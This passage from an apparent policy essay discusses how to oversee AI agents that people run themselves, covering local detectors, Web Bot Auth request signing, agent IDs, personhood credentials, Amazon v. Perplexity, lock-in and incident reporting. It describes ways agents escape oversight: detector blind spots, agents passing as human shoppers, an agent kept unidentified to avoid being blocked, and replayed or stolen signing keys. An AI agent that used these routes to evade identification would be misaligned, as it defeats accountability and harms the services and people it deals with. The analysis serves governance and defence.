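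These favourable results come from a single workstation. Most of the agents kept a connection open, which made them easy to spot. Canale and Soulis had also corrected two of the detector's rules after seeing earlier versions fail the same tests. An agent that connected intermittently showed up in about one scan in three. The detector missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one that used an unlisted relay, and one inside a Linux system running within Windows. Canale and Soulis also say that a determined user with administrator rights can defeat such a tool. That describes almost anyone running an agent on their own computer, which an employer usually has no legitimate reason to inspect.

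### The privacy cost

Chan and colleagues warn that compute providers could infer sensitive facts about the customers they watch. A handful of companies dominate the market, so watching their customers would come close to watching much of society. Those companies may also protect the information poorly. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a civil liberties group, argued that the sensitive information collected through the proposed identity checks would make cloud companies attractive targets for attackers. It also objected that making them give customer records to the Commerce Department would bypass the existing requirement for a subpoena, court order or warrant.

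Chan and colleagues suggest limiting how much detail and how many records an outsider gets. A regulator that wants to know how common large agent deployments are needs only totals. Researchers might receive individual records without names. An investigator who needs a name would have to show a compelling reason, get an independent adjudicator's approval, or both. Chan and colleagues note that routine access to names can be justified in some cases, and cite the American futures market regulator, which collects identifying information on traders above a certain size. They also suggest that cloud companies disclose what they collect and what governments ask for, and that a third party might hold the logs.

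Chocron and colleagues build some of this into their tracing method. The host runs the search itself, so the police or the airline never see unrelated conversations. It accepts requests only from authorised parties and logs them for audit. But the host still has to scan every session in the time window, and with hidden properties, some of its matches will belong to people who have done nothing wrong, so they want somebody to review each match before the host acts on it.

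## Can the services that agents use act as checkpoints?

A fully local agent can sort files and draft letters without anyone else noticing, but to get the traveller to Lisbon it needs an airline to sell the ticket and a bank to pay for it. Chan and colleagues' second proposal for self-run agents relies on this dependence. A bank could refuse any agent that lacks an identifier from a deployer the bank trusts, and the identifier could confirm that the agent has permission to make payments. The bank would not need to know where the model runs, so the check would apply equally to agents in a data centre and on a home computer.

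The bank needs an identifier that others cannot copy. Websites have long relied on the internet address a request comes from and on the user-agent string, a line of text in which a program gives its name. But any program can send any string, and cloud companies reassign addresses between customers. A cryptographic signature is much harder to fake.

### How a signed request works

Web Bot Auth is a way for programs to sign their requests to websites. Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many websites, proposed it in May 2025. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft. If the traveller's home agent used it, a request to the airline would go like this:

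1. The agent's program creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key at a fixed place on a web domain that the traveller controls.
2. For each request, the program assembles a short message. This contains the airline's domain, the address of the public key, the time of signing, an expiry time, a fingerprint of the key and a label for the protocol.
3. The program computes *signature = Sign(private key, message)* and sends the result with the request.
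4. The airline rebuilds the message from what it received, fetches the public key and computes *Verify(public key, message, signature)*. The check fails if anyone has changed the message or signed it with a different key. The airline also checks the expiry time.
5. The airline decides what to do with the request. It can serve it, slow it down or refuse it.

The minimum signature covers the airline's domain but not the page or the details of the booking. Until it expires, anyone who obtains a copy can attach it to a different request to the same airline. An agent can prevent this by also signing the page address and a digest of the contents. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures last no more than 24 hours. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare suggests about a minute.

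A stolen key is a bigger problem, because the draft has no way to revoke one. The traveller can only take the public key down, and each website keeps accepting it until its stored copy expires. If the airline keeps copies for 24 hours and fetched one just before the traveller removed the key, it could accept requests signed by a thief for almost another day.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key that matches the published public key signed the message. Meunier and Major say that it does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. A signature also cannot show which model is running or whether anybody monitors the agent or keeps a log, since an operator can put the same key into any program. If the airline blocks an operator, the operator can set up a new domain with a new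 key. The draft does not try to prevent this, because it is meant for "honest clients that want to be recognised across requests".

A signature does let the airline tell that today's request comes from the same source as last month's, and treat that source according to its record. But how much the airline learns from a signature depends on what it already knows about the key's owner. If it recognises OpenAI's key, it knows whom to call about a fraudulent booking, but it learns almost nothing from a key on a domain registered yesterday.

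Most of the known signers are large companies. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only agent that Staufer and colleagues found signing its requests for their 2025 index. Google has since begun signing, but Rijo reports that it signs only some requests, calls its use experimental and advises websites to keep checking IP addresses. Amazon's service for hosting agents signs with one key for the whole service, and Amazon plans to add keys for individual customers. Cloudflare checks signatures across its network, but it counts traffic as verified only if the operator has registered its key with Cloudflare. Visa and Mastercard have built systems for agent payments on the same signing technology.

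A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, adopted the draft on 1 September 2026. It remains a work in progress.

A website may still not know which customer an agent is acting for, even when the agent carries a company's signature. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes how agents act for millions of people while websites see only the intermediary. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) explains that one remedy is a hashed user ID, a scrambled code that lets a site act against one account without blocking everyone who uses the same agent.

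The traveller's home agent, by contrast, has only one user, so its key identifies that person at every site it visits. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to an individual makes tracking possible and prefer keys that represent a company or a role.

### Identifiers for people who run their own agents

In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose an identifier linked to more information. Each running instance of a system, such as one chat session, would have its own ID, linked to the kind of facts an agent card holds and to any other agents the instance had started. If an agent that makes scam calls divided the work among several others, investigators could follow the links back to the first agent.

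This design relies on deployers to issue the IDs. For people who run their own agents, the paper suggests a free, automatic service that works with the software they already use to run models, so that they can request an ID and attach it. Without something like this, according to the paper, services that demand IDs could lock these people out or force them to use a deployer. The paper leaves the practical details of issuing these IDs to later work.

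Issuing an ID may be easier than making sure a service can rely on it. A service can rely on an ID only if nobody altered it on the way, it comes from its claimed author, it belongs to the agent presenting it, and the author is trustworthy. Existing technology can help with the first three conditions. *IDs for AI Systems* leaves the fourth aside, but the author's trustworthiness becomes the main difficulty when an operator writes the description of his own agent. An automatic service could confirm that he controls a key, but not his claim that the agent has a spending limit and keeps a log.

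### Agents that look like people

An agent can avoid an identifier check by using a website as a human visitor would. Chan and colleagues acknowledged this in 2024, but thought many operators would still choose the interfaces that services build for programs, because these are easier to use. At the time, agents had trouble with pages designed for people. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) warned that agents might soon be able to use such pages, which could make it urgent to move agents into separate channels. By 2026, ordinary customers could use agents that shop by looking at the same pages as human shoppers.

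Websites already recognise a lot of automated traffic. Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) reports that over half the traffic reaching the sites it serves is automated, and that agents are the fastest-growing part. But these figures don't show how often traffic is misclassified, because an agent that passes for a person is counted as human.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes CAPTCHAs, the puzzles and background checks meant to tell people from programs, as generally unreliable, but the studies it cites date from 2020 to 2023. Agents have improved a lot since then, so those results are a poor guide to how often a site would recognise one today. The software engineer interviewed by Bollinger and colleagues suggested that a fully local agent may be especially hard to recognise.

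A test for agents can miss some agents and wrongly flag some people, and both errors matter. In an invented example, 100,000 people and 1,000 disguised agents try to buy tickets from an airline on the same day, and the airline's test catches 90% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people. The test flags 900 agents and 1,000 people, so more than half of those flagged are people, and 100 agents still get through. The airline would lose some sales if it refused everyone flagged, but it could give them a second check instead.

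A service could not solve the problem by refusing every unsigned request, because people's browsers do not normally sign requests. Meunier and Major say that a missing signature is not evidence that the sender is a program or is hiding anything.

### Proving that a person is there

A service could instead ask for proof that the customer is a person. Banks already check identity documents for some transactions, and Chan and colleagues suggest that other services could check them for high-risk actions. They note that agents might use forged or stolen documents.

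Identity checks would take away some of honest customers' privacy. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that reducing anonymity can endanger people's safety, discourage whistleblowers and make people less willing to share new ideas. It proposes safeguards, such as having a trusted intermediary hold the customer's name and release it only to authorised parties. Another option is a personhood credential, which shows that a real person is responsible for an account without revealing who they are.

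Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google and Microsoft are developing a related protocol, PACT, to verify that web traffic is legitimate without tracking users (Constantin, 2026, *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge*).

Even a perfect personhood credential would not reveal the traveller's agent, because the traveller is a real person. The credential shows that a person is behind the account, but not whether that person or an agent is operating it. It would be more useful against a thief who wanted to open thirty accounts, provided that each person could get only one credential.

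### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main legal dispute over such checks concerns Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity. Its built-in Assistant can shop on Amazon for the user. According to the court opinion quoted in *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026), the Assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on what to do next. The Assistant therefore has a deployer, even though it acts in the user's own browser.

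Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to use the store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon identify and block the Assistant. Few companies, or people who run their own agents, will volunteer an identifier whose main effect is to get their agent blocked.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar California law. It argued that a customer's permission was not enough to authorise access. In March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney temporarily barred Perplexity's Assistant from Amazon. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary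 injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* reports. On appeal, Amazon called the tool "a textbook violation" of both laws (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Urges 9th Circ. To Uphold Block On Perplexity AI Bot*).

The opposing argument is that the customer visits the store, using the Assistant as a tool. The Ninth Circuit appeals court accepted this reasoning, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents* reports, and lifted the ban on 4 August. The institute and the American Civil Liberties Union had urged the court to reject Amazon's broader reading of the laws. The judges also thought that a ban would burden Perplexity unnecessarily and restrict a developing technology, according to Retail Insight Network's *US court overturns Amazon injunction*.

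Amazon asked the full court to reconsider. On 10 September the court left the decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling is narrow. It concerns a temporary ban, and the judges limited it to the facts before them. They did not order Amazon to admit agents, so Amazon can presumably still turn away those it recognises. But for now, Amazon has failed to use anti-hacking law against the maker of an agent that does not identify itself. With a fully local agent, there would be no company in Perplexity's position to sue. Amazon would have to work out which customers were using agents and then act against them individually, perhaps by closing their accounts.

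### The risk of lock-in

If checkpoints did work, they could give a few companies a great deal of power, an objection Chan and colleagues raise to their own proposal. If banks and shops accept only agents from certified deployers, people will have to use those deployers even if the deployers log far too much, whether because a government demands it or because the companies have captured their regulator. The approved agents may also not suit some people, such as those who need an agent that works in a less widely spoken language. If most people end up with the same few deployers, a failure at one of them will affect more of society.

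The new protocols give some grounds for this worry. Cloudflare helped write Web Bot Auth, checks signatures for the websites that use its service, and decides which agents count as verified. *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative* (Montti, 2026) describes PACT as gatekeeping and notes that Google, Shopify and browser makers support it. An open standard helps a home operator only if websites accept keys from people they don't know.

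Chan and colleagues' first reply is to make certification free, following the model of Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that automatically gives websites the certificates they need for secure connections. With open-source software and a similar issuer, the traveller could add an accepted identifier to a home agent in minutes. This would largely solve the problem of access, but services can learn little about how a holder behaves from an identifier that anyone can get automatically.

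A service would learn more from stricter certification, but only if the certifier carried out its checks. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of TRUSTe, which often certified websites' privacy practices without checking them. A 2009 study by Edelman found that sites with TRUSTe's certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

A second reply is to require identifiers at only a few services. Chan and colleagues would start with those where misuse could be most serious, such as scientific platforms that handle pathogens or dangerous chemicals, and would prioritize business use over personal use. *IDs for AI Systems* adds large financial transactions and services that contact people, such as telephone networks. It proposes letting agents without IDs keep using other services, perhaps at a slower rate. This seems the most practical of the replies, because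 a laboratory supplier has fewer customers than an online shop and more reason to check each one. But it would not cover harm at ordinary sites, and MJ Rathbun needed only a code-sharing site and a blog.

Finally, the law could reward operators who comply instead of shutting out those who do not. If a self-run agent caused harm, a court could be more lenient with an operator who had used an identifier and kept logs. Chan and colleagues point to American health privacy law, where following recognised standards can reduce fines, and to a 2023 government proposal to shield companies that follow good cybersecurity practice from private lawsuits. Such protection could persuade a business with assets to protect, but it gives an operator who expects to stay anonymous no reason to comply.

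### What the law asks of operators

In 2026, the laws that apply to people who run their own agents mainly cover what the agents do. For example, paying with a stolen card is fraud whether a person or a program fills in the form. Laws that require these people to make their agents visible are harder to find.

The EU AI Act comes closest to requiring agents to identify themselves. Article 50 requires providers of AI systems that interact directly with people to ensure those people know they are dealing with AI. This duty covers contact with humans, not requests to a website's servers, and the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use. A traveller whose home agent books a flight online therefore probably has no duty under the Act to attach an identifier. It is less clear whether Article 50 applies to a hobbyist who builds an agent that writes to strangers.

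Official standards do not fill the gap. Web Bot Auth is still a draft, and operators can choose not to sign their agents' requests. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists agent identity standards among the missing prerequisites for other controls. It describes the open internet as a setting with no central authority over agents. Its framework assumes that an organisation governs at least one of the agents in any interaction, so it does not directly analyse interactions between two people's personal agents.

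### Reports from those an agent deals with

When nobody can monitor an agent from the inside, the people and businesses it deals with may still notice that something is wrong. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes a system for collecting their reports and lists monitoring locally run agents as one use. An airline could report a series of bookings made with stolen cards, and a bank could report the payments. Other agents could also file reports, since they may come to see much of what agents do. Combining these reports might reveal a pattern that no single business could see.

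A report can only contain what the reporter knows. If the agent was anonymous, the airline may have only a passenger name and a card number, and both could be stolen. Scott Shambaugh had a detailed public record of MJ Rathbun's activity but could not name its operator. If an agent carried an identifier, even a key with no name attached, investigators could at least connect reports from different businesses about the same source.

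The system would also attract false reports, which agents can write convincingly and in large numbers. An attacker could use these reports to distract regulators from a real incident. Requiring reporters to prove they are people would help, though it would bring back the privacy problem and shut out reports from agents. Companies might also hesitate to report incidents that make their products look unsafe, so the paper suggests confidential reporting, as in aviation.

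Someone would then have to act on the reports. Several civil society groups already collect AI incident reports, but as of 2025 no scheme committed a government or the industry to respond to them. The deployer is the natural recipient of complaints about a company's agent, but the paper leaves open which organisation should respond when an agent runs on its operator's own hardware.
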